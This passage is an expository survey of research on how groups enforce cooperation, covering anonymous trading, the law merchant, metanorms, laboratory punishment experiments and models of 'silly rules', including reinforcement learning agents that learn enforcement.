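Suppose the fishers sell their catch in a large market, where traders meet in random pairs and do not recognise one another. A cheat may never meet his victim again, and traders learn nothing about other people's deals. Each trader can be honest or cheat, with the same payoffs as in the two-fisher game: each gets 3 if both are honest and 1 if both cheat, and if only one cheats, he gets 5 and the other gets 0.

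In *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, Kandori (1992) showed that honesty can survive even here. Each trader is honest until someone cheats him, and after that he cheats everyone he meets. The traders he cheats do the same, so the cheating spreads until it reaches the person who started it.

With only two traders, this strategy is Grim, which needs a discount factor of 0.5. With four, the first cheat has a good chance of meeting someone who is still honest in the next period and earning 5 again, so the required discount factor rises to about 0.69. Wolitzky notes that the patience required depends on the logarithm of the number of traders, so it rises slowly as markets grow. The number of cheats can at most double each period, so cheating takes at least 10 periods to reach 1,000 traders and at least 20 to reach a million.

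Second-order free riding hardly arises in this market, because a trader punishes by cheating, and cheating pays more than honesty in any single deal. But a patient trader who has just been cheated may prefer to stay honest for a while, to slow the collapse of a market he profits from. If traders expect this, the threat of punishment is no longer credible.

*Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (Ellison 1994) solves this problem by making the punishment milder. For example, a public lottery might occasionally end the punishment, after which everyone goes back to being honest. The odds are set so that an honest trader is just indifferent about starting to cheat. Cheating becomes more attractive as more of the others do it, so a trader who has already met a cheat prefers to join in. Ellison also found that this arrangement survives a small number of mistakes.

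It breaks down if even a small share of traders always cheat. Takuo Sugaya and Wolitzky proved that if each trader has some fixed chance, however small, of being a habitual cheat, then in a large enough anonymous market almost everyone cheats almost all the time, no matter how patient they are. With 1,000 traders and a 1 per cent chance, the market has about ten habitual cheats, give or take three. One more makes almost no difference to what anyone else experiences, so an honest trader can start cheating without setting off any punishment that he would not have suffered anyway.

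Recognising faces does not help if any two traders rarely meet. A trader learns about one partner per deal, so he needs on the order of 1,000 deals to learn about 1,000 people, and by then the threat of punishment is too distant to matter. Gossip helps because in one conversation a trader can pass on his opinion of everybody.

Spreading defection also fits some markets badly. A buyer who receives one bad fish still expects the next seller to be honest, so refusing to buy would leave him worse off, and he again has a reason not to punish.

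### Labels and what they have to record

Kandori's other main result is that new partners can punish a cheater without ruining the market for everyone else if each trader carries a reliable label showing how he has behaved. Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, give a simple version. A trader who broke the rules in the last period must be honest in this one while his partner cheats him. A trader who fails to punish when he should has also broken the rules, so his next partner punishes him. With the payoffs above, this works at any discount factor of at least two thirds, however many traders there are.

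The label has to record more than whether someone cheated, or traders will not punish a known cheat by cheating him back. Cheating an honest partner gains a trader 2 now, so to keep him honest, a bad label must make him lose at least 2 in future trade. When he meets a known cheat, he gets 1 by cheating him and 0 by being honest. If cheating the cheat also earns him a bad label, he will be honest instead, because he would lose more in future trade than he gains now.

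One solution is to record whom a trader cheated, so that partners can tell a justified punishment from ordinary fraud. Another is to let traders walk away. A trader who expects honest treatment does not want to leave, so nobody mistakes leaving for an attempt to exploit a partner. Wolitzky reports that when traders can leave, a record of each trader's own conduct is generally enough.

### A judge who cannot force anyone to pay

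Milgrom and colleagues also replaced personal memory with a record keeper. Their model is based on the medieval law merchant, a body of commercial law that private judges applied, and on the trade fairs of Champagne. No two traders ever meet twice. An honest deal earns each trader 1, and someone who cheats an honest partner earns more. Each period runs as follows:

1. Each trader can pay the judge to say whether his partner has an unpaid judgment on record.
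2. If both asked and neither has one, they trade honestly. Otherwise each is free to cheat, which amounts to refusing to trade.
3. A trader who asked and then lost to a cheat can pay to bring a complaint.
4. The judge establishes the truth and awards damages if the complaint is valid.
5. The cheat either pays or refuses. If he refuses, the judge keeps the unpaid judgment on record for good.

In one example, an inquiry costs a third of the profit from an honest deal, a complaint costs 3, cheating earns 7, and the discount factor is 0.9. Half of any payment is lost in transfer, so when a cheat pays 6 in damages, his victim receives only 3.

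| Temptation | What the trader gains | What he loses |
|---|---|---|
| Cheat an honest partner | 6 (7 instead of 1) | 6 in damages |
| Drop a valid complaint | 3 in costs | 3 in damages |
| Refuse to pay damages | 6 | 6 in future trade (9 × 2/3) |
| Skip the inquiry | 1/3 | 1 from this period's deal |

None of these departures leaves a player better off, though the first three leave him no worse off. With a discount factor of 0.85, future trade would be worth only 3.8, so a cheat would refuse to pay 6. His victim would expect this and not complain, so the judge would never hear of the fraud.

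The model deals with free riding by combining a service to the trader with a service to everyone else. A trader who inquires about his partner protects himself and also learns whom to shun. If he skips the inquiry, he saves money but cannot complain about being cheated, so his partner will cheat him. Nobody cheats in equilibrium, so traders pay only for inquiries, not for complaints or damages.

This system depends on the judge and on the people who report to him. Milgrom and colleagues consider a judge who threatens to ruin honest traders' reputations unless they pay him, and show that the system can survive some such threats. Modern record keepers also have trouble getting honest reports. Wolitzky cites a study by Gary Bolton, Ben Greiner and Axel Ockenfels, who found that eBay sellers in 2006 and 2007 retaliated against bad ratings by giving bad ratings in return. In 2008 eBay switched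 to rating only sellers.

The history behind the model is in doubt. Edwards and Ogilvie, in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, found that public institutions enforced contracts at the fairs, and that the fairs rose and declined with the policies of the public authorities. If they are right, the model still shows that judges who could not use force could sustain trade, but the fairs, its best-known example, are not evidence that this happened.

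### Punishing people who fail to punish

A metanorm is a norm that requires people to punish those who fail to punish. The political scientist Robert Axelrod tested the idea by simulation in *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986). He began with a simpler game that had no metanorm.

Twenty agents each have a level of boldness and a level of vengefulness between 0 and 1. Each opportunity to defect comes with a random chance of being seen by each of the other agents. The agent knows this chance and defects if its boldness is higher. Defecting adds 3 to its payoff and subtracts 1 from every other agent's. An agent that sees a defection punishes it with a probability equal to its vengefulness. Punishment subtracts 9 from the defector's payoff and 2 from the punisher's. After four rounds, the most successful agents leave two copies of themselves and the least successful leave none, with occasional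 random mutations.

A defector gains 3, but if each of the 19 other agents has a 10 per cent chance of seeing the defection, and all punish what they see, the defector can expect to lose 19 × 0.1 × 9 = 17.1. However, punishing lowers an agent's own payoff, and forgiving agents benefit from the deterrence without that loss, so vengefulness tends to decline and boldness then rises. Axelrod ran the game five times for 100 generations each and got three different kinds of result, but concluded that the norm would usually collapse.

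He then added the metanorm. If an agent sees a defection and lets it pass, any other agent that notices can now punish it. Each punishment takes 9 from the punished agent and 2 from the punisher. The norm held in all five runs.

Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, rebuilt both games and ran each 1,000 times for up to a million generations, which was not feasible in 1986. They confirmed Axelrod's conclusion about the first game. In the metanorms game, the norm was almost always in place after 100 generations, as he had found, but it usually collapsed in the long run.

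| Change to the metanorms game | Long-run result |
|---|---|
| None | The norm usually collapses |
| Mutations a tenth as frequent | The norm collapses sooner and rarely recovers |
| Penalty for not punishing, and the cost of imposing it, cut to a tenth | The norm collapses quickly |
| Agents reproduce by winning random contests between pairs | The norm almost always collapses |
| Gain from defecting raised from 3 to 10 | The norm holds in almost all runs |

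The collapse begins when the norm is working well. If nobody defects, vengeful and forgiving agents earn the same, so average vengefulness can drift downwards by chance. Hardly anyone is likely to see the few defections that still occur, so an agent that leaves one unpunished is also unlikely to be caught. By the time defections become common again, too few agents may be willing to punish them. A larger temptation to defect helps because it produces more visible defections, which expose the agents that do not punish.

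Galan and Izquierdo also consider Axelrod's payoffs extreme. An agent can gain at most 3 per round by defecting but could in principle lose 3,078 for failing to punish. They cite Toshio Yamagishi and Nobuyuki Takahashi's observation that people may grumble at someone who is late for a meeting, but seldom at colleagues who did not complain about it.

The game also uses a single number for an agent's willingness to punish defectors and its willingness to punish non-punishers. This assumption removes the problem of who will enforce the metanorm. If the two kinds of willingness could vary separately, Galan and Izquierdo expect that agents who followed the norm without enforcing it would gain the advantage. Whether the two are linked in people is an empirical question, and Mathew's findings about the Turkana cover only one group.

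### Evolution can stabilise almost any rule

Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson modeled a similar strategy in *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups* (1992). Their "moralists" cooperate and punish anyone who fails to cooperate or fails to punish. If the punishment is heavy enough, a population of moralists is stable, meaning that a few people who behave differently will do worse and die out or change their ways.

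The same argument works for a rule that helps nobody. Suppose all ten households on the lake believe that everyone must paint their door blue each spring, which costs 1. A household that refuses saves 1 but loses 9, because each of its nine neighbours punishes it by 1. If one of those neighbours paints its own door but doesn't punish the refuser, it saves 0.5 but loses 8, because the other eight punish it too. Everyone does best to go along, although every household would be better off without the rule.

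The moralist strategy explains how a rule can last but not how it starts. A single moralist among nine unpainted houses would pay 1 for paint and 4.5 to punish everyone, and would change little. Boyd and Richerson describe another case, in which punishers can get started because one individual gains enough from cooperation to be willing to coerce the whole group alone. Punishers then coexist with people who cooperate only after being punished. This is less likely in a large group, where there are more people to coerce.

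In *Why People Punish Defectors* (2001), Joseph Henrich and Boyd reduced what punishers lose by enforcing rules at the higher levels. They assumed that people copy successful neighbours but also slightly tend to copy whatever most people do. Suppose each household on the lake breaks the rules by mistake one time in a hundred, and a punisher loses 0.5 for each lapse he punishes.

| Lapse that the household punishes | Expected lapses by others per season | Cost per season |
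|---|---|---|
| Setting nets | 0.09 | 0.045 |
| Failing to punish netting | 0.0072 | 0.0036 |
| Failing to punish that failure | 0.0005 | 0.00025 |

Each level has less to punish than the one below, so punishers have less of a disadvantage. At some level, even a weak tendency to copy the majority outweighs that disadvantage. Punishment at that level then makes it worthwhile to punish at the level below, and so on down to the nets. But the same tendency also preserves a majority that does not punish. Henrich and Boyd therefore add competition between groups, in which the habits of successful groups spread to others.

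### Waiting until there are enough punishers

Lone punishers fare badly in these models because they punish even when it will achieve nothing. In *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare* (2010), Boyd, Herbert Gintis and Samuel Bowles have potential punishers signal their willingness first, at a small loss to themselves, and punish only if enough of them have signalled. The punishers' total loss from punishing someone also shrinks as more people join in, as it might when a crowd confronts a thief.

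On the lake, three households are enough to deter netting. If a signal costs 0.05, a household that signals alone loses only that amount and then stays at home, whereas an unconditional punisher would lose 0.5 and gain nothing. Punishers in this model can therefore spread from a low starting point, provided they end up in the same groups somewhat more often than by chance. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles assume a small degree of genetic relatedness within groups, which they consider realistic for early humans. Groups that reach the threshold also earn more on average, because the gains from cooperation exceed the cost of punishing.

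If the threshold is low, a few people bear most of the burden of punishing, but if it is high, a group with few punishers never reaches it. The signals also need to be honest. A household that signals and then stays at home saves 0.5, so the others need to notice its absence and respond. This is easier if the punishers act together in public than if each punishes privately.

### Handing the job to a specialist

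A group can also appoint a specialist to punish violators. In *Sustaining Cooperation*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky compare this with enforcement by the community and stress that the specialist also needs a reason to punish.

Suppose the lake has nine fishing households and a warden who, unlike Tsebelis's, sees every violation without going on patrol. Each household that complies gives a benefit of 0.3 per season to the warden and every other household. If the warden ever fails to punish a violator, everyone permanently stops complying. He would then lose 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 in every later season, a total of 24.3 at a discount factor of 0.9, so he is willing to spend up to that much on punishing a violator.

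If the other eight households also stopped complying for a season after each violation, the violator would lose a further 0.9 × 8 × 0.3 = 2.16. The warden also benefits from their compliance, so he would lose the same amount and be willing to give up 2.16 less to punish the violator. The net effect on the violator depends on how much harm the warden can do with each unit he gives up.

| Violator's loss per unit the warden spends | Lost through weaker punishment | Gained from the households' response | Change in deterrence |
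|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.32 | 2.16 | −2.16 |
| 1 | 2.16 | 2.16 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.08 | 2.16 | +1.08 |

Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that if each unit of payoff the specialist gives up to punish always takes at least one unit from the violator, the most cooperative arrangement leaves violators entirely to the specialist. He punishes them once, as hard as he is willing to, and then everyone resumes cooperating. The community disciplines the specialist. If his punishments are less effective, the group should also withhold some cooperation from the violator, or exclude the violator if it can do so without hurting anyone else.

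A warden does not fish, so a village that appoints one loses a producer. According to their formula, a group of ten with a discount factor of 0.9 is certain to do better without a specialist only if the first unit he spends on punishment lowers a violator's payoff by less than about 0.011. For a group of three with a discount factor of 0.2, the threshold is 0.57. Both figures assume that the group would benefit from more cooperation than it can sustain. Large, patient groups therefore have more to gain from a specialist than small, impatient ones.

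Specialists also make a group less vulnerable to accidents. If a violation alone can set off a general collapse, one mistake is enough to cause it. With a warden, the collapse starts only if a household breaks the rule by mistake and the warden also fails to respond. If each happens independently once in 100 cases, both happen once in 10,000.

The threat that controls the warden is the weak point, because to carry it out the households have to know that he failed in his duty and then give up cooperation that benefits them all. They had good reason to make the threat before he failed, but afterwards they would all gain by agreeing to forgive him. A warden who can hurt violators can also rob innocent people. Acemoglu and Wolitzky treat this as much the same problem as getting him to punish correctly, though a village might find an armed warden harder to control than a lazy one. They also suggest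 a hierarchy in which senior enforcers discipline junior ones and the community has to control only those at the top.

### What people do in the laboratory

Most of these models assume that people punish only when they benefit from it. Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter tested this in *Altruistic Punishment in Humans* (2002), in which 240 students played a public goods game in groups of four. Each student received 20 money units per round and could contribute any number of them to a common project. Each unit contributed paid 0.4 to every member of the group, so it cost the contributor 0.6 but earned the group 1.6. In the rounds with punishment, students then saw what the others had contributed and could pay 1 unit to take 3 from any of them. Groups changed every round and nobody met the same person twice, so a punisher could not gain if his target later contributed more.

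Over six rounds with punishment, 84 per cent of the students punished at least once. In about three quarters of all punishments, someone who had contributed more than average punished someone who had contributed less. In the last round with punishment, 39 per cent contributed everything they had, while 59 per cent contributed nothing in the last round without it.

A student might still have punished in the hope that punishment would spread and later benefit him, as in the models of spreading defection. *Unobserved Punishment Supports Cooperation*, a 2010 study by Drew Fudenberg and Parag Pathak, tested this by not telling participants whether anyone had punished them until after ten rounds. Participants still punished each other, and contributions held up, perhaps because people correctly expected others to punish low contributors. This suggests that many people simply want to punish, a motive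 missing from the models with purely self-interested agents.

Bystanders punish too, though less than victims do. In *Third-Party Punishment and Social Norms* (2004), Fehr and Urs Fischbacher gave one player 100 points, which he could share with a second player who had none. A third player had 50 points and could use them to punish the first, who lost three points for each one spent. Almost two thirds of these observers punished players who gave away less than half, and they punished smaller gifts more heavily. On average, though, one observer's punishment was too small to make selfishness unprofitable.

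People sometimes punish those who follow the norm. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008), Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter report a similar public goods game, which 1,120 participants in 16 cities played in fixed groups for ten rounds. In some cities, participants often punished people who had contributed as much as they had or more, perhaps in revenge for earlier punishment. Average contributions in the game with punishment ranged from 18.0 out of 20 in Boston to 5.7 in Athens. Punishing cooperators was more common where surveys found weaker norms of civic cooperation and a weaker rule of law.

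This is a serious problem for a designer who assumes that members will punish only violators. In the lake model, giving every household the power to take 1 from any other can only strengthen the ban on nets, but in some of the cities Herrmann and colleagues studied, that power could weaken the ban because households would be punished for complying as well as for using nets.

Even well-aimed punishment can leave a group worse off. In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (2025), Mohammed Alsobay, David Rand, Duncan Watts and Abdullah Almaatouq examined when this happens. They varied 14 features of the game, including its length and whether players could talk to one another, and collected 147,618 decisions from 7,100 people under 360 conditions. Allowing punishment consistently raised contributions, but its effect on earnings, after the costs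 of punishment, ranged from a gain of 43 per cent to a loss of 44 per cent.

Whether players could communicate was the best predictor of punishment's effect on earnings. Other useful predictors were whether people had to opt in or out of contributing, whether they could contribute part of their money, how long the game lasted and whether they could see one another's earnings. These features also interacted; for instance, the benefit of a longer game depended on whether the players could communicate. So even an experiment that reliably shows that punishment raises contributions is a poor guide to whether punishment will benefit a group under different conditions.

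### Whether real communities punish this way

The philosopher Francesco Guala accepts that people punish in these experiments but doubts that this explains cooperation outside them. In *Reciprocity: Weak or Strong?* (2012), he reviewed anthropological and historical evidence and found little sign that small societies depend on individuals who accept a personal loss to punish others. People gossip about offenders, mock them, avoid them or move away. When a group does something more drastic, its members usually agree on it first, which spreads the burden and reduces the risk of revenge. In the experiments, by contrast, each player can privately and anonymously take money from someone who often cannot retaliate.

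Gintis and Fehr replied that costly punishment may be rare because the threat of it works. This fits most of the models, in which nobody punishes in equilibrium. But it makes the theory difficult to test, because punishment would also be rare in a village where nobody was willing to punish. Gintis and Fehr also argued that group punishment still requires individuals who are willing to take part, so coordination makes punishing less costly but members still need a motive.

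Field evidence partly supports each side. Loukas Balafoutas and Nikos Nikiforakis staged small violations, such as dropping litter, in front of strangers at an Athens underground station for *Norm Enforcement in the City* (2012). A few people objected, at some risk to themselves, but most did nothing. Sarah Mathew and Boyd found in *Punishment Sustains Large-Scale Cooperation in Prestate Warfare* (2011) that the Turkana punish warriors for cowardice and desertion, sometimes with beatings. But an offender's age-mates typically decide on a beating and carry it out together, so they are closer to the punishers who signal first than to Fehr and Gächter's students.

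Guala's view also has some support from theory. Wolitzky connects it with the result about walking away, since people who avoid a cheat do not have to prove afterwards that they were justified. Avoidance works for trade, where each person can refuse to deal with a cheat. It works less well for protecting spawning fish, because a household that sets nets at night still benefits from its neighbours' restraint even if they shun it. The village has to exclude the household from something else it values, such as the smokehouse.

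### Choosing a mechanism

It helps to consider first how much members lose by punishing, because a group in which they lose little may not need anything elaborate. If members can safely refuse to deal with a violator, the main problem is telling them whom to refuse. If punishment means confronting someone who may hit back, the group needs a way to act together or a specialist. Signals are worthwhile only if they are much less of a burden than punishing, as they were on the lake.

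In a group of two or three, members can retaliate in person, and a specialist enforcer would take up a large share of the workforce. In a village of ten, several households can punish together, and members will probably notice who didn't take part. A market of thousands needs gossip, records or enforcers. Any two people there seldom meet, so personal memory is of little use, and a few habitual cheats are enough to undermine the threat of spreading defection.

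Turnover weakens every mechanism that depends on future benefits. In the law merchant example, traders need a discount factor of at least 0.9. If they cared about future trade as much as present trade but had a 15 per cent chance of leaving the market after each period, the discount factor would be 0.85 and the system would fail. Records are also less useful when a cheat can return under a new name. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick showed in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001) that a group can discourage this by making newcomers accept worse terms until they have earned trust. Honest newcomers also get these worse terms because the group cannot tell them from returning cheats, and the resulting loss rises with the number of newcomers.

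Who can see violations also matters. A record keeper relies on victims who know they were cheated and are willing to report it. A metanorm is more demanding because members have to observe both the violation and each other's responses to it. If only a few people can see what happened, it may be better to assign punishment to them than to ask everyone to act on rumours.

People seem to take this into account when they can choose. In *Governing Collective Action in the Face of Observational Error* (Markussen, Putterman and Wang, 2017), participants in a public goods game voted between punishing one another and a central scheme of fines. In some versions, one or both schemes had a 10 per cent chance of misreporting each contribution. The scheme with more accurate information was always much more popular, and errors reduced support for peer punishment more than support for central fines. On the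 lake, where nets go out at night, the neighbours might therefore prefer fines from a warden with a good lantern to punishing one another on suspicion.

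## Testing whether the group withstands doubt about enforcement

A household on the lake keeps its nets ashore partly because it believes its neighbours would punish a violator. Suppose three families move away, or a rumour spreads that someone netted last spring and went unpunished. The remaining households may be as ready to punish as ever, but each now has reason to doubt that the others are. In *We're going to live in a world of bots* (The Monkey Cage, 2018), Gillian Hadfield describes how such doubt spreads. People who think others are cheating unpunished don't want to be suckers, so they watch one another for signs of who still follows and enforces the rules.

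A modeller can make a group's members less sure about enforcement without changing enforcement itself, then count how many stay. The modeller can also cut the number of punishers until membership is no longer worthwhile, and see how quickly people leave. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call a group robust if it survives the first test and adaptable if it breaks up quickly in the second. They argue that rules with no practical point can help make a group both robust and adaptable.

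### Important rules and silly rules

In their terms, a rule is important if an agent who follows it directly benefits another agent. Speed limits are important because they make other people's journeys safer. A rule is silly if following it gives no other agent a direct material benefit, as with most dress codes. On the lake, the ban on nets is important and the rule about painting doors blue is silly.

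People may care a great deal about the silly rules they follow. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues take an example from ethnographers who studied the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers and keep the arrows warm in smoke. On nine foraging trips in one season they carried 402 arrows and used nine, because they shot most of their game with shotguns. One man makes much longer arrows and uses bright feathers. The other villagers mock him, and he doesn't socialise with them.

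### How the model works

This is the model of victims and bystanders described at the start. Each period runs as follows:

1. Each member decides whether to stay in the group. A member who leaves gets 0.
2. The members who stay meet in random pairs, and chance selects a rule for each pair.
3. Punishers pay a small cost, c, to show that they will punish violations, and their partners see this.
4. Chance makes one member of the pair the potential victim and the other the bystander. Both learn whether the rule is important or silly.
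5. An outsider complies with the rule if the bystander is a punisher and breaks it otherwise.
6. Under an important rule, the victim gains 1 if the outsider complies and loses 1 if he doesn't. Under a silly rule, the victim gets 0 either way.

Each member either always punishes violations or never does, and members don't know the share of punishers, θ. Under an important rule, a victim's expected payoff is θ − (1 − θ), or 2θ − 1, which is 0.2 if 60 per cent of members are punishers and −0.2 if 40 per cent are. Leaving aside the cost of signalling, membership is worthwhile if punishers are in the majority.

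Members estimate θ by counting. Each starts with two numbers that stand for punishers and non-punishers already seen, and adds 1 to the matching number after each meeting. The estimate is the number for punishers divided by the sum of both.

| Starting numbers | Estimate at the start | After three non-punishers | After three punishers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30:20 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| 1.2:0.8 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.84 |

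Both members start with the same estimate, but one is as confident in it as if they had watched 50 interactions, and the other as if they had watched two. If 60 per cent of members are punishers, the chance that a member's first three partners are all non-punishers is 0.4³, or 6.4 per cent. In a group of 100, this would happen to about six members.

Such bad luck matters because a member who leaves never comes back. Outside the group he sees no more signals, so his estimate stays the same and he has no new reason to return. A member who stays learns from each meeting, so it can make sense to stay for a while even with an estimate below one half. How long he should stay depends on what he expects to lose in the meantime.

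### What silly rules add

Let d be the share of interactions that fall under silly rules, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the density. They assume that silly interactions come on top of the important ones and do not replace them. At a density of 0.9, members have ten interactions in the time that would otherwise contain one. Each interaction follows sooner after the last, so the discount factor per interaction, γ, has to rise:

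γ_d = 1 − (1 − d)(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9 and d = 0.9, the new discount factor is 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99. Without silly rules, a member's future interactions are worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 important ones today. With them, the important interactions are worth 0.1 × 1/(1 − 0.99), which is also 10. The adjustment therefore keeps the value of important interactions the same, so any difference between the groups comes from the silly rules.

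Without silly rules, the member whose estimate has fallen to 0.24 has an even chance of being the victim in his next meeting. As the victim he would expect 0.24 − 0.76 = −0.52, so the meeting is worth −0.26 to him before any signalling cost. At a silly-rule density of 0.9, only one meeting in ten involves an important rule, so his next meeting is worth −0.026 before that cost. He learns just as much from it, because he sees whether his partner is a punisher whether the rule is silly or important.

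The extra observations also make mistakes less common. The table below shows how often a member who started at 1.2:0.8 would be on the wrong side of one half if he stayed for the time it takes to have three important interactions.

| True share of punishers | No silly rules (3 observations) | Density of 0.9 (30 observations) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6, so he should stay | Wrong 35% of the time | Wrong 10% of the time |
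| 0.4, so he should leave | Wrong 35% of the time | Wrong 18% of the time |

If signalling does not reduce payoffs, a high enough density removes almost all uncertainty about the share of punishers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this by considering a member who watches 1/√(1 − d) interactions, where d is the density, and then decides once whether to stay. At a density of 0.9999, he watches 100 interactions, of which an expected 0.01 are important. As the density approaches 1, the number of interactions he watches grows without limit, while the expected number of important ones falls towards zero. He therefore learns the share of punishers at almost no risk, and would gain almost nothing from being told it at the start.

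### What silly rules cost

The proof no longer applies once signalling reduces a punisher's payoff, because punishers have to signal in silly interactions too. If 60 per cent of members are punishers, each important interaction is worth 0.1 to a member on average, since he is the victim half the time. But a punisher loses c/(1 − d) to signalling for each important interaction.

| Density | Signals per important interaction | Total if c = 0.02 | Total if c = 0.0005 |
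|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.0005 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.10 | 0.0025 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.005 |

At a cost of 0.02, a punisher breaks even at a density of 0.8 and loses by staying in the group if the density is higher. At a cost of 0.0005, the signals hardly matter.

These figures follow the model's verbal description, in which only punishers lose c. The printed payoff formulas differ from that description.

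| Member | Pays or receives, according to the text | According to the formulas |
|---|---|---|
| Punisher as victim | Pays c | Pays c |
| Non-punisher as victim | Nothing | Receives c |
| Punisher as bystander | Pays c | Receives c |
| Non-punisher as bystander | Nothing | Pays c |

The formulas are probably a slip, since they reward bystanders for being punishers, which reverses the purpose of the cost. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues kept the conflict in the version they published in 2019, and neither version specifies which payoffs the simulations used. Anyone who rebuilds the model should try both sets of payoffs, although the choice makes little difference when c is as low as 0.0005.

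### Three simulations

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated groups of 100 agents, with 1,000 groups for each setting.

| | Calm | False alarm | True alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of punishers | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Members' starting numbers | 30:20 | 1.2:0.8 | 1.2:0.8 |
| Is membership worthwhile? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Effect of many silly rules | More members leave and more groups collapse as signals become more expensive | More groups survive and they keep more members, if signals are cheap | Groups collapse sooner, if signals are cheap |

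In the calm case, members already know roughly how many punishers there are, so they learn little from silly rules but still bear the signalling cost. When that cost was 0.02, groups with many silly rules soon collapsed, while those with the fewest kept their members throughout.

After the false alarm, about 75 per cent of the groups with a silly-rule density of 0.9 still existed at the end of 250 time steps, with an average of 50 members. Groups with fewer silly rules did worse, and those that survived lost most of their members before their numbers settled. Abundant silly rules gave groups a clear advantage but hardly made them stable. About a quarter of these groups still collapsed although membership was worthwhile, and a group counted as surviving even if it had only two members left.

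When the alarm was true, most of the groups with many silly rules collapsed within a few time steps, while the others took much longer. Each time step is long enough for a member to expect one important interaction, so at a density of 0.9 it contains ten meetings. The dense groups therefore reacted quickly when measured by harm suffered, but less quickly when measured by the number of meetings. If silly rules took time away from fishing or trade, as arrow-making does among the Awá, part of the advantage would disappear.

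The alarm is also mild, because members who start at 1.2:0.8 still think that 60 per cent of the others are punishers and are only less sure of it. A rumour that nobody punishes any more would be closer to starting them at 0.8:1.2, which puts their estimate at 40 per cent when the true share is 60 per cent. That starting point would be a harder test of robustness.

### Learning to enforce a taboo

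In the 2018 model, agents know from the start how to punish and what counts as a violation. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues removed part of that assumption in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020). They used deep reinforcement learning to train agents, each a neural network, that saw only coloured pixels and had to learn how to move, eat and punish. The researchers gave a fuller analysis in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022).

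Eight agents at a time, from a population of 12, collect berries in a small two-dimensional world for 1,000 steps. There are 24 types of berry, each worth 4 points. One type is poisonous. Starting 100 steps after an agent eats it, each berry that agent eats is worth only 1 point. By then the agent has usually eaten many other berries, so it has trouble working out which type was poisonous.

Agents can also fire a beam at one another, which takes 20 points from the agent that fires and 35 from its target. If an agent eats a forbidden berry, the others see it change colour, but it can't see the change itself. An agent that hits a marked violator receives 35 points, for a net gain of 15, and the mark disappears.

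The experiment had three conditions. In the first, no berry was forbidden. In the second, only the poisonous berry was forbidden (an important rule). In the third, a harmless berry was also forbidden (a silly rule).

The agents learned to avoid the poison with either set of rules, because the penalty came much sooner after they ate the berry than the effects of the poison did. They never learned to avoid it without rules. After the early learning, groups with rules also earned more than groups without them, even counting what they lost by punishing.

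Groups with the silly rule earned more than groups with only the important rule in the middle of training, but the advantage did not last to the end. When Köster and colleagues divided training into ten equal periods, the advantage was statistically significant in the fourth, fifth and sixth, and remained so in the fourth and fifth after they corrected for making ten comparisons. The experiment used only 15 populations for each set of rules. The 2020 and 2022 papers report identical test statistics for this comparison, so they count as one experiment rather than a result and its replication.

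Köster and colleagues explain the advantage by the order in which agents learn. Agents fire at everyone at first, but they soon stop hitting unmarked agents, which only loses them points, and get better at hitting marked ones. Eating forbidden berries then leads to larger losses, and only after that do agents learn to avoid them. Two forbidden berries produce more violations early on, so agents get more practice at punishing. Chasing a violator takes the same skill whichever berry it ate, but agents must learn to recognise each forbidden berry to avoid it. By the later stages, agents with two forbidden berries ate fewer forbidden berries in total than agents with one.

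To test this explanation, the researchers compared populations within each condition. Populations that punished more in the first fifth of training spent much less time poisoned in the second fifth when only the poisonous berry was forbidden, with a correlation of −0.79. With the silly rule, the correlation was −0.39, which could be due to chance in a sample of 15. The researchers then placed trained agents alone in an empty room with either a single berry or a single marked agent. Agents trained with the silly rule were quicker to punish the marked agent and more reluctant to eat the poisonous berry. The correlations were again strong in one condition (−0.86) and uncertain in the other (−0.46).

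In the 2020 paper, some populations with only the important rule learned to punish accurately and then went back to hitting unmarked agents, while populations with the silly rule did not relapse. Köster and colleagues also varied the number of players, the number of berry types and the delay before the poison took effect. The silly rule tended to help more in crowded worlds and where the poison was harder to identify, but the pattern was irregular. The benefit was largest with eight players, the number in the main experiment.

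This experiment tests how a group acquires reliable enforcement, rather than repeating the 2018 test of robustness, because its agents can't leave and the researchers never shake their confidence. The results also depend heavily on the rewards. An agent earns almost four berries' worth of points for punishing either kind of violation, so it has no reason to leave punishing to others. Köster and colleagues acknowledge showing only that agents with more chances to practise learn faster that punishing is rewarded, not that punishment would evolve. A second important rule might offer the same practice without the waste, but a group can add one only if there are other poisonous berries nearby to forbid, whereas it can forbid as many harmless ones as it likes.

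### Members who are tempted themselves

Since 2020, researchers have used silly rules to test language models, and experimental economists have studied why people follow pointless rules. The human experiments are relevant to a weakness of the 2018 model, in which only outsiders break the rules. A member who loses faith can leave but can't stay and cheat, although Hadfield described members who do so in her account of suckers.

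In *Why people follow rules*, Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025) gave 14,034 people, most of them recruited online, simple tasks with an arbitrary rule. In the main version, participants moved a circle across the screen while a sum of money fell by one unit per second. The rule was to wait at a red light until it turned green. Waiting cost a participant about half the money and helped nobody. Between 55 and 70 per cent waited, although they were alone and anonymous and nobody would punish them for breaking the rule.

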